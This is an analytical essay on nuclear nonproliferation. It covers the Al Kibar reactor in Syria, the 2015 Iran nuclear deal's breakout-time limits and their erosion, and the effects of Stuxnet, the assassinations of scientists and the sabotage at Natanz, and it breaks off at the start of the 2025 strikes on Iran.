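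Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered the cooling system, and the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and its design was very efficient for making weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged". Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* that the agency's board unanimously closed the investigation in September 2026.

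The largest remaining gap concerns reprocessing. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says that the IAEA linked one of the related sites to "planned reprocessing activities". This supports the American inference of 2007 but suggests that Syria's separation plant was planned rather than operational. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes the Institute for Science and International Security as saying that the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help is still unknown. If Syria had yet to build the plant, its first bomb was further off than the reactor's start-up date implied.

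### Why Syria did not rebuild

Other governments took years to find the first reactor, so their failure to notice a second proved little while Assad was in power. Access since his fall has improved the evidence. Inspectors have reported remnants of the old project but no successor. Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site*, which draws on reporting by Axios, describes the facilities that survived the raid as mostly inactive. Syria's barite purchases also suggest that it stopped early. Its atomic energy commission had been buying large quantities of the mineral, which makes concrete better at blocking radiation, but after the raid it asked the supplier to halt deliveries and never took the rest.

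The civil war began in 2011, too late to explain why the work stopped, but it helps explain why the work never resumed. The first reactor had taken about six years to build, so a replacement begun in 2008 would still have been unfinished when the war broke out. Assad then lost control of much of the country, including most of Deir ez-Zor.

Dependence on North Korea is a better explanation for the first few years. Syria had bought a design that no other country was building. The American officials believed North Korea had sold it for cash, so in principle Syria could have paid again. But the United States now knew about the deal and was using it to press North Korea in talks about North Korea's own nuclear programme. The officials hoped their detailed evidence would convince North Korea that hiding such activities was pointless, and Assad could have drawn the same conclusion about a second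 reactor. They also said that North Korea was still helping Syria with missiles. Since the two governments had not fallen out, it is more likely that exposure and the risk of another raid had made reactors in particular not worth buying.

Losing a supplier does not always end a programme. Iraq turned to enrichment after it lost Osirak, but Syria had nothing like Iraq's scientific workforce. In 2008 Syrian officials cited a shortage of skilled people as proof that the building could not have been a reactor. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the shortage was probably real and would explain why Syria bought a foreign design.

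The uranium found in 2026 complicates this explanation. Syria made tens of tonnes of reactor fuel on its own soil, so it had more industrial capacity than outsiders could confirm in 2008. It is unclear how much of that capacity was Syrian. One of the American photographs showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant in Syria with the head of the Syrian atomic energy commission, so North Korea may well have supplied the process and the supervision. Stricker and Sharawi write in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* that Syria now has no known ability to make such fuel.

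Syria thus kept a full load of fuel for years after the raid but had no reactor to put it in. The strike had hit the part of the program that Syria was least able to replace. Syria probably stopped mainly because it depended on outside suppliers and had little expertise of its own, with fear of a second raid as a further deterrent. The lack of public humiliation may also have helped, but there is no direct evidence of Assad's reasoning, and he had enough practical reasons to stop without it. In an interview with Al-Monitor, the analyst David Makovsky warned against expecting the apparent success in Syria to be repeated in Iran, which by then ran its own enrichment plants.

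### The Islamic State argument

In the summer of 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured most of Deir ez-Zor province, including the area around Al Kibar. Defenders of the raid often argue that without it the group would have seized a nuclear reactor. This is a serious argument, since even a group that could not make a bomb could have used spent fuel to spread contamination or threatened to do so.

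What would have happened without the strike is less certain than the argument implies. Assad would have had far more reason to defend a working reactor than an empty stretch of desert. His army held part of the provincial capital and its airbase through a siege of about three years, so it could hold ground there that it valued. It might also have moved the plutonium out before the province fell. At the Yongbyon reactor's production rate, a reactor that started in early 2008 could have made nearly 40 kg by then, or almost five significant quantities. If Syria had also built a reprocessing plant, the greater danger might have been Assad having nuclear weapons while fighting a civil war.

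Nobody in 2007 could have based a decision on the rise of Islamic State in Syria. The argument also compares the raid with doing nothing, but Bush's alternative was to have the reactor dismantled under threat. If that had worked, Islamic State would have found no reactor either. The events of 2014 therefore do not show whether Israel was right to bomb before trying diplomacy.

A broader version of the argument could have been made at the time. Plutonium and spent fuel last much longer than most governments, and a state that seems able to guard them may collapse. That was a reason to prevent the reactor from starting, by whatever means. The hidden uranium later presented a milder form of this problem. Officials in the new government said they had not known that one of Assad's secret storage sites held nuclear material, according to Ynet. Israel had bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad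 fell to keep anyone from getting in.

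## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Iran made its own centrifuges and could always build more, whereas Syria could not replace the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The governments that wanted to slow Iran down therefore ended up negotiating over how much uranium it would enrich. On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, many of them for ten or fifteen years, and in return the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015).

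American negotiators chose the deal's limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Iran kept to them until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. By March 2022 its breakout time was about a week.

### From two or three months to a year

In October 2013 Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told senators that Iran would need up to a year to produce a nuclear weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran would have needed two to three months at the time to produce the material for one. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the April 2015 framework, also put the breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year.

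Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. For ten years, the deal limited it to enriching with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, all at its main plant at Natanz. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The Wisconsin Project published breakout times that can be used to separate the effects of the centrifuge and stockpile limits.

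| Centrifuges running | Starting from ample low-enriched uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (the number in October 2015) | 1.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 6,104 (the number Iran could keep installed) | 2.4 months | 10 months |
| 5,060 (the number Iran could run) | 2.9 months | 12 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges alone would have lengthened the breakout time from 1.6 months to 2.9 months, and removing the enriched uranium stock alone would have lengthened it to 6.8 months. The effects multiply, so together the two measures lengthened it to twelve months. The stock limit had the larger effect and was also due to last five years longer than the centrifuge limit.

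The last column assumes that Iran has no enriched uranium. The permitted 300 kg was a little over a quarter of the feed needed for one bomb, and on Richard Garwin's figures it would shorten the breakout time for 5,060 centrifuges from 12.5 months to about 10.4. The official estimate of a year or more presumably allows for the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades.

The 3.67 percent cap on enrichment kept Iran's uranium stock from getting closer to weapons grade. Before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran had accumulated about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, which the Arms Control Association describes as nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further.

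The one-year figure also depended on Iran not reinstalling its surplus centrifuges. Iran did not have to destroy them, and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m machines went into monitored storage in another hall of the Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) put the breakout time at seven months if Iran reinstalled them, and described this as likely if the government made a dash. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had warned of this problem in February 2015, noting that North Korea had reversed similar disabling measures faster than expected. Inspectors would have noticed at once if Iran took the machines out of storage, but the dash could still have taken much less than a year.

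Breakout time is measured by the quickest route to a bomb, which under the deal was uranium. Redesigning the heavy-water reactor at Arak kept plutonium from becoming quicker, but it did not add to the twelve months. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* puts the original design's output at one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Under the deal, Iran had to fill the old reactor vessel with concrete, build a version that would make less than a kilogram a year, and send all its spent fuel abroad. It also gave up reprocessing for fifteen years. Converting the reactor back would have taken at least a few years.

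Inspections reduced the time other governments would need to notice a dash for a bomb, although they did not lengthen the breakout time either. For fifteen years the IAEA could visit Natanz daily, and instruments there would measure enrichment levels continuously. Inspectors could also monitor centrifuge rotor production and track Iran's uranium from the ore onwards, so Iran would have needed secret supplies of rotors and uranium to run a secret enrichment plant. In *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, Samore, Allison and colleagues thought that intelligence agencies would probably find a hidden plant but might miss smaller violations, such as weapons research by a few people.

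The negotiators also tried to speed up the response, with a procedure called snapback. A party that believed Iran was in serious breach could take the matter through about 35 days of dispute resolution and then notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return thirty days later unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. In the text of the deal, in USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), Iran warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop honouring its commitments.

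According to official American estimates, the deal hardly changed how long Iran would need to build a weapon. Sherman had put it at up to a year in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by 2015, US intelligence agencies thought the steps other than making the material would take Iran a year, and that Iran could work on them while it enriched. The total under the deal was therefore still about a year, but other governments could watch more of it. Before the deal, Iran could have made the material, the one step that inspectors could measure, in two or three months and done the rest in hiding. Under the deal, making the material would have taken the whole year.

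### The expiry dates

Most of the limits began on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps and the other parties lifted sanctions.

| Provision | Due to end |
|---|---|
| Resolution 2231, and with it the snapback procedure | October 2025 |
| Limit of 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s | January 2026 |
| Schedule for introducing better centrifuges | 2029 |
| 300 kg stock limit and 3.67 percent cap; bans on reprocessing and on enrichment at Fordow, a smaller plant deep underground | January 2031 |
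| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to undeclared sites | No end date |

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the deal would leave Iran with a vast nuclear programme and lift the restrictions on it in about a decade (quoted in Gulf News, *Excerpts from Netanyahu's speech and rejoinder from Obama*). A month later, President Obama conceded much of this in an interview with NPR (2015), saying that by years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time might have shrunk "almost down to zero". The State Department said he had misspoken. That August, in NPR's *Obama* (2015), he revised the figure to "a matter of months", roughly what it had been before the deal.

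At first, outsiders could not check either answer because Iran's enrichment schedule for years 11 to 13 was confidential. A diplomat leaked it to the Associated Press in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then published its provisions. Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 better centrifuges and add one full cascade of each of its two most advanced models. The Institute calculated that this would roughly triple Iran's enrichment capacity, to about 14,600 SWU a year, and cut its breakout time to four months by the end of year 13. The Arms Control Association had said that capacity would stay the same in those years. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* had estimated about ten weeks for year 13, apparently by assuming that Iran would run every advanced centrifuge it was allowed to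 make, which the leaked schedule did not permit.

The State Department responded to the leak by saying that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" after year 10 (CBS News, *AP*). This was fair until 2031, while the stockpile limit lasted. After that, with ample low-enriched uranium, the capacity planned for year 13 could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about six weeks. Iran said it intended to build up to 100,000 SWU a year, which would cut that time to less than a week. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Program* gives a similar estimate of a few days or weeks if Iran expanded as planned.

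By 2016, little about the numbers remained in dispute. The administration had promised a breakout time of at least one year for ten years, and the critics were right that it would shrink to weeks or less some time after fifteen years. The argument was about whether a delay of that length was worth the sanctions relief.

### What the delay was supposed to achieve

Defenders of the deal pointed out that, under its terms, inspections would outlast the limits. Tracking centrifuge rotors and uranium ore into the 2030s would have made a secret plant harder to build. At Natanz, though, inspections would have been less useful once the breakout time fell to a week. An inspector who visited every day might report a breakout on its second day, but other governments would still have had only days to respond. Those governments would also have lost snapback in 2025, more than five years before the stockpile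 limit ended. Samore and colleagues, a bipartisan group, expected it to be hard to rally support for new sanctions after fifteen years of Iranian compliance. Iran could also withdraw the extra inspection rights at any time, as it did in February 2021.

The other defence was that Iran might want different things after ten or fifteen years. Obama hoped that sanctions relief would strengthen its more moderate politicians, and he agreed with his interviewer that Iranian businesspeople trading with the world would not want sanctions back. The United States had stopped South Korea and Taiwan largely because they depended on it, and the deal might have given Iran something comparable to lose. But that dependence would build slowly, and Iran started with much less of it. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who would make the decision, was 76 in 2015 and still in office in January 2026, when the centrifuge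 limit was due to end.

Obama argued that even if Iran did not change at all, the deal would give the United States more than a decade of safety and leave a future president with all the options Obama had. He was nearly right. A president in 2031 would have known far more about Iran's programme and could still have ordered an attack, but Iran would have had better centrifuges and no sanctions coalition would have been in place.

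Critics also objected that the deal did not address Iran's missiles or motives. The objection about missiles is the weaker of the two, because a missile without a nuclear warhead is a conventional weapon, and Iran would have wanted something in exchange for giving up its missiles, quite possibly looser limits on enrichment. Iran could, however, keep improving its missiles while the limits on uranium held, and UN restrictions on its missile trade would lapse by year eight, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline*.

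The complaint about motives is harder to answer, because the deal did nothing about Iran's fear of the United States and Israel or its hostility to them. Obama replied that he wanted limits because he could not count on the regime changing. That is a good reason to have limits, but it does not justify letting them expire. If Iran's aims stayed the same, a cap that ended in 2031 would only postpone the crisis, unless the United States used the time to try to change those aims or to extend the cap. It had done little with the eight years that the Agreed Framework gave it in North Korea.

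### Compliance, withdrawal and breach

By January 2016 Iran had got rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and taken out the core of the Arak reactor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy-water limit in 2016, but the IAEA otherwise found it in compliance. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put Iran's breakout time at about a year.

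By then the United States had been out of the deal for eight months. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018, objecting mainly to the deal's terms. In *Remarks by President Trump on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) said that Iran could comply fully and still be close to a breakout before long, and he called the expiry dates "totally unacceptable". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Ending United States Participation* criticized the deal for "at best delaying" Iran's ability to pursue a bomb.

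The other parties stayed in the deal. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Deal Minus the United States?* reported that President Hassan Rouhani promised to keep complying if Iran still got the benefits the deal had offered. Iran did not get those benefits, because the restored American sanctions also penalised foreign companies, most of which left. After a year, Iran began to exceed the limits in steps, notifying the IAEA before each one and offering to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring, and that April, after an explosion at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 percent.

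| Date | Breakout time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2–3 months | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2015 | 2–3 months | White House |
| January 2019 | about 12 months | Dan Coats, director of national intelligence |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association (unofficial) |
| January 2021 | 3–4 months | Antony Blinken, incoming secretary of state, citing public reports |
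| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | State Department |
| February 2023 | about 12 days | Colin Kahl, Pentagon |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Antony Blinken, secretary of state |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Kahl told a congressional committee that Iran's breakout time was twelve days, KEYT reported. This was longer than the State Department's estimate a year earlier, even though Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown since then, so the officials must have used different assumptions. Breakout time had also stopped being informative by this stage, because it could hardly fall any further after March 2022 while the stock kept growing. By November 2024, US intelligence judged that the stock would be enough for more than a dozen weapons if Iran enriched it further.

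President Biden wanted to return to the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. They came close to an agreed text in 2022 and then failed. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. It also wanted the IAEA to drop an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The deal had also lost some of its value. State Department officials acknowledged that restoring every limit would no longer restore the one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran would keep what it had learned since 2019 even if it shipped out uranium and dismantled machines. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that even in the best case, breakout time might soon be a matter of months.

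Britain, France and Germany began the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Their right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension in the Security Council and lost the vote. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

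Snapback was supposed to punish a serious breach in about two months. The Europeans used it six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, when the approaching expiry date forced the decision. They had waited largely because they feared that using it would end the deal and might drive Iran out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's breaches were small at first, and a penalty that also destroys the agreement is hard to use against small breaches. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the UN Security Council held that it had forfeited the right by withdrawing from the deal.

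### How much the deal tested

The main limits were supposed to last through four American presidential elections, but Donald Trump, who won the first, abandoned them. An NPR interviewer had raised this possibility with Obama in April 2015, when a Republican presidential hopeful was already promising to revoke the deal on his first day in office. Obama said he was confident that any president would know better than to do that. Congress had never ratified the deal as a treaty, so American law did not prevent Trump from leaving it.

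The United States left the deal in its third year, so the deal never tested whether ten or fifteen years might change Iran's choices, or what Iran would do when the limits expired. Iran did accept limits that kept its breakout time at one year, and it complied with them under close inspection for more than three years, the last year under renewed American sanctions.

The withdrawal was a better test of the critics' alternative. Samore and colleagues recorded that opponents in 2015 argued the United States could reject the deal, keep up the economic pressure even if other governments objected, and eventually get better terms. They thought fear of attack would limit Iran's nuclear advances in the meantime. They were right that the United States could keep up the pressure, since its sanctions severely damaged Iran without European support. But Iran did not agree to better terms, and its nuclear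 program advanced substantially. The Bipartisan Policy Center had warned that the deal would let Iran's breakout time fall below three weeks in year 16, around 2031. Without the United States in the deal, Iran's breakout time fell below that level about nine years sooner.

It is much less clear that any of this changed when Iran would build a bomb. US intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and still believed in 2025 that Khamenei had not restarted it. If they were right, Iran's leaders had no plan to build a bomb while its breakout time rose to a year and then fell to a week, so the deal did not postpone one. The fall still mattered because it left other governments very little time to find out if Iran's leaders had changed their minds. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, seven months before the first limits on its enrichment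 capacity would have expired.

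## Covert sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, 2009-2021

The United States used sabotage as well as negotiation to try to slow Iran's enrichment without a war. Israel also used sabotage, and seems to have continued after the United States returned to diplomacy. Between 2009 and 2021, malware and explosions destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists. The best-documented attack probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, yet the plant's output rose. After the last attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

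### Stuxnet and the output of Natanz

Stuxnet is malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz and became public in the summer of 2010. Journalists have traced it to a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially admitted making it.

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, is inferred from inspection reports. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2010), Iran had installed 8,610 centrifuges at Natanz by late January 2010 but was enriching with only 3,772. It had disconnected machines in 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines that winter. A tenth of Iran's fragile centrifuges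 could fail in an ordinary year, but this time about as many seem to have failed within a few months.

The three analysts called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures at Natanz, but they could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the malware targeted. Poor manufacturing might also have caused the failures. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

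PBS's *Obama Intensified Cyberwar Against Iranian Nuclear Program* (2012) quotes an account by the journalist David Sanger that gives a similar number but a later date. Sanger reports that an attack in the summer of 2010 temporarily stopped nearly 1,000 of 5,000 working centrifuges. The inspection reports do not show a drop of that size then, so either the stoppage was too brief for them to record or Sanger's sources misdated the earlier loss.

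The table shows output, in kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and the number of centrifuges. It draws on IAEA inventories, including the October 2010 inventory in IAEA (2010), and on two analyses from the Institute for Science and International Security, *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010) and *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011).

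| Period | Centrifuges enriching | Output per month | SWU a year per centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to November 2009 | about 5,000 in spring, 3,936 by November | 81 kg | 0.5–0.6 |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | 3,772 | 117 kg | 0.9 |
| February to October 2010 | 3,772, rising to about 4,800 | 125 kg | about 0.9 |
| Year to August 2011 | about 5,900 | 150 kg | 0.7–0.9 |

Monthly output of enriched uranium rose by more than 40 percent in the same winter that Iran lost centrifuges to Stuxnet. Albright and Walrond suggest this was because most of the centrifuges still running were in the oldest section of the plant, which already worked better. When Iran brought the damaged section back into use, the plant's efficiency fell again. In the year to August 2011, Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce what about 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Stuxnet may have shortened the lives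 of centrifuges it did not break, but many were also nearly five years old, and the design had never been reliable.

Iran's breakout time therefore got shorter during the attack. Albright and Walrond estimate that the plant's capacity rose from about 2,500 to 3,400 SWU a year, which would cut the time needed to enrich a given stock by about a quarter. The stock was also growing. In March 2010 they thought Iran could turn it into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in six months or less. A year later Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated that this would take just over two months, though he assumed that a bomb needed only 20 kg of highly enriched uranium.

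### How long was the delay?

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to more than five years. The highest is from the security company Kaspersky Lab, which said Stuxnet might have set Iran back "five years or more", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Sanger reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had recovered steadily.

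The best-known sceptical studies appeared in 2013. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) argued that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the inventory data showed no setback, though she allowed that output might have grown faster without the attack. The political scientist Jon Lindsay used much the same data in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* and concluded that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work Here's Why*).

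The output figures alone cannot support a delay of 18 months. The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, about half as many as were still enriching. If those 1,804 had all worked as well as the others from November 2009 to October 2010, Iran would have made about 630 kg more low-enriched gas than it did. It made that much in the next five months. Even a five-month delay overstates Stuxnet's effect, because the damaged section had been performing badly before the winter.

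A longer delay is plausible only if Stuxnet also stopped Iran from expanding the plant. Natanz did stop growing. Iran had designed the plant's first hall for more than 23,000 centrifuges, but the number installed peaked at almost 9,000 in November 2009 and was about 8,000 two years later. But sanctions were also restricting a special steel the machines required, and Iran was building the Fordow plant at the same time. Iran Times reported that the Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, and that losing 1,000 would therefore hurt. That estimate proved too low, since Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013.

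Sanger said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges. He reported that managers fired people and took working machines offline while they looked for the fault. Such disruption could have slowed the programme without reducing the monthly output of uranium. In February 2011 the Institute concluded, according to TradeArabia, that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. That conclusion fits the evidence better than a two-year delay or no delay.

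Lindsay also offers a reason why the effect was small. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, he points out that the attack depended on secrecy, so its designers settled for making the plant less efficient instead of wrecking it. If thousands of machines had failed at once, the operators would have known they were under attack. Once they found out, security researchers around the world helped them fix the weaknesses for free.

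Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet may have been "of net benefit" to Iran. She thought Iran had learned from it to protect its plants better, and that it had let the programme advance quietly while the world believed there had been a major setback. The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker because the IAEA was publishing Iran's output every few months, and Jones and others were already using those figures to argue that the attack had failed.

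### Did it prevent a war?

Defenders of Stuxnet can also argue that it was meant to delay an Israeli attack as much as Iran's nuclear programme. According to Wikipedia's *Operation Olympic Games*, American officials involved Israel deeply in the operation partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran's nuclear plants. Time gained this way depends on whether Israel's leaders believed they could safely wait, not on the number of centrifuges destroyed.

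Some evidence suggests that a mistaken belief in a long delay helped to keep the peace. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran would not have a bomb before 2015, later than earlier Israeli warnings had suggested. Around the same time, The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* presented Iran's technical troubles as an opening for American diplomacy. The interim nuclear agreement followed in November 2013, and Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025. If the belief did help, the misperception that Barzashka counted as a gain for Iran also benefited everyone who wanted to avoid a war.

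But Israel had other reasons to hold back. The United States and several Israeli security chiefs opposed a strike, and Israel's air force would have struggled to destroy Fordow. Israeli talk of an attack peaked in 2012, when Stuxnet was already public and output at Natanz had passed its earlier level. No published record shows that Israel's leaders had decided to attack and then changed their minds because of the sabotage. Stuxnet more likely strengthened the position of Israeli officials who already wanted to wait.

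The claim that Stuxnet gave time for negotiation has a similar weakness. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article, argues that the worm delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a settlement but did not push either side to negotiate. By the Cato Institute's figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, so the negotiators began with a much harder problem than they would have faced in 2009. Sabotage could still have helped by limiting the number of centrifuges while sanctions took effect, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of the sanctions, which were also restricting Iran's supplies.

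### The killings of scientists

Assassins killed at least four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. One of the dead, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, was a manager at Natanz, and Iran later named the enrichment plant after him. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later.

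The effect of these killings is even harder to measure than the effect of Stuxnet. Centrifuge inventories do not show the loss of an engineer, and output at Natanz kept rising throughout the period. The killings may have frightened others out of the work or kept recruits away, but they could also have made the programme a patriotic cause.

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh near Tehran. Western governments believed that he had led the weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003. His expertise was in organising bomb development, not in enriching uranium, so his death could have lengthened the time Iran needed to build a weapon but not its breakout time. He had had about two decades to train successors, and no public evidence shows how much Iran still depended on him.

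### From an explosion to 60 percent

The killing of Fakhrizadeh came between two attacks on Natanz. The first, an explosion in July 2020, destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Iran responded by announcing that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains, where it would be harder to attack, rather than by enriching to a higher level. Iraq had responded similarly to the Osirak raid, by hiding its later work.

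Iran's response to Fakhrizadeh's death was faster and more political. Within a week, parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and required the government to end the extra inspections under the 2015 deal unless sanctions relief came soon. Rouhani's government objected that the law would damage diplomacy, but Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and stopped the extra inspections in February.

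On 11 April 2021, days after talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal had begun in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iranian officials admitted the damage only after initial reports that there was none, and accounts of it conflicted. Israeli media attributed the explosion to Israel, whose government opposed the deal, and the White House said the United States had played no part. The Arms Control Association thought whoever was responsible may also have wanted to derail the talks.

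Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 60 percent. An Iranian diplomat quoted by Crisis Group promised to replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 more with 50 percent greater capacity. Iran had its first batch of 60 percent enriched uranium by 16 April, according to *Iran produces first batch of 60% enriched uranium* (2021), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

### Cause or occasion?

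Iran described 60 percent enrichment as a response to the attack, as SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021) notes, but its officials also gave other reasons. Its envoy to the IAEA cited better medical isotopes. A government statement in The Algemeiner's *Iran Says 60% Enrichment Meant to Show Ability to ‘Respond to Terrorist Sabotage’* (2021) said the step showed Iran's technical capacity and that Iran could quickly reverse it if the United States lifted sanctions. Iran had offered much the same bargain with each breach of the deal since 2019.

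There is good evidence that Iran was already considering both steps before the attacks. Lawmakers had been working on the enrichment bill before Fakhrizadeh was killed. In February 2021, seven weeks before the Natanz explosion, Khamenei said that Iran might enrich to 60 percent if it needed to. Iran had also escalated without a visible attack to respond to. It first enriched to 20 percent in February 2010, months before Stuxnet became public, and said it needed the material to fuel a research reactor.

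Even so, sabotage probably determined when Iran passed the bill and when it began enriching to 60 percent, and it may have determined whether Iran took the second step at all during the talks. Parliament had the bill before the killing but passed it in the week after, over the government's objections, when voting against it would have looked weak. In April 2021 Iran had just begun talks that might have lifted the sanctions, so it had reason to avoid a provocative step unless something changed. The explosion weakened its bargaining position by damaging centrifuges it could have traded away, and enriching to 60 percent restored some of that leverage. The broader escalation had begun with the American withdrawal from the deal and would very likely have continued without any explosions.

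Publicity may explain part of the difference from 2009. While Stuxnet was secret, Iranian managers blamed their own staff and equipment, so their leaders had no attack to answer. The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the blackout at Natanz were clearly attacks, and the public knew about them. Iran's leaders therefore had to respond, unlike Assad after the unacknowledged raid on Al Kibar.

The April attack did more harm than good if its purpose was to lengthen breakout time. Iran could replace the lost centrifuges, whereas its new stock of 60 percent uranium needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Within a year its breakout time had fallen to about a week, and further damage to the centrifuges at Natanz could no longer lengthen it much unless an attacker also removed or destroyed the stock.

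## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and the war of 2026

By the spring of 2025 Iran could have made the material for a bomb in less than a week. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's enrichment plants, and eight days later the United States joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three plants inspectors knew were running, but no inspector has seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium since. A second, longer war began in February 2026. It killed Iran's supreme leader but did little further damage to the nuclear programme. Nobody has verified an Iranian decision to build a bomb, before the strikes or since.

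### The twelve-day war

Davenport (2025) reports in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Four days into the campaign, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a weapon. On the public evidence, the campaign was preventive, aimed at what Iran might later do with a very short breakout time. It began shortly before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold their sixth round of talks on a new deal.

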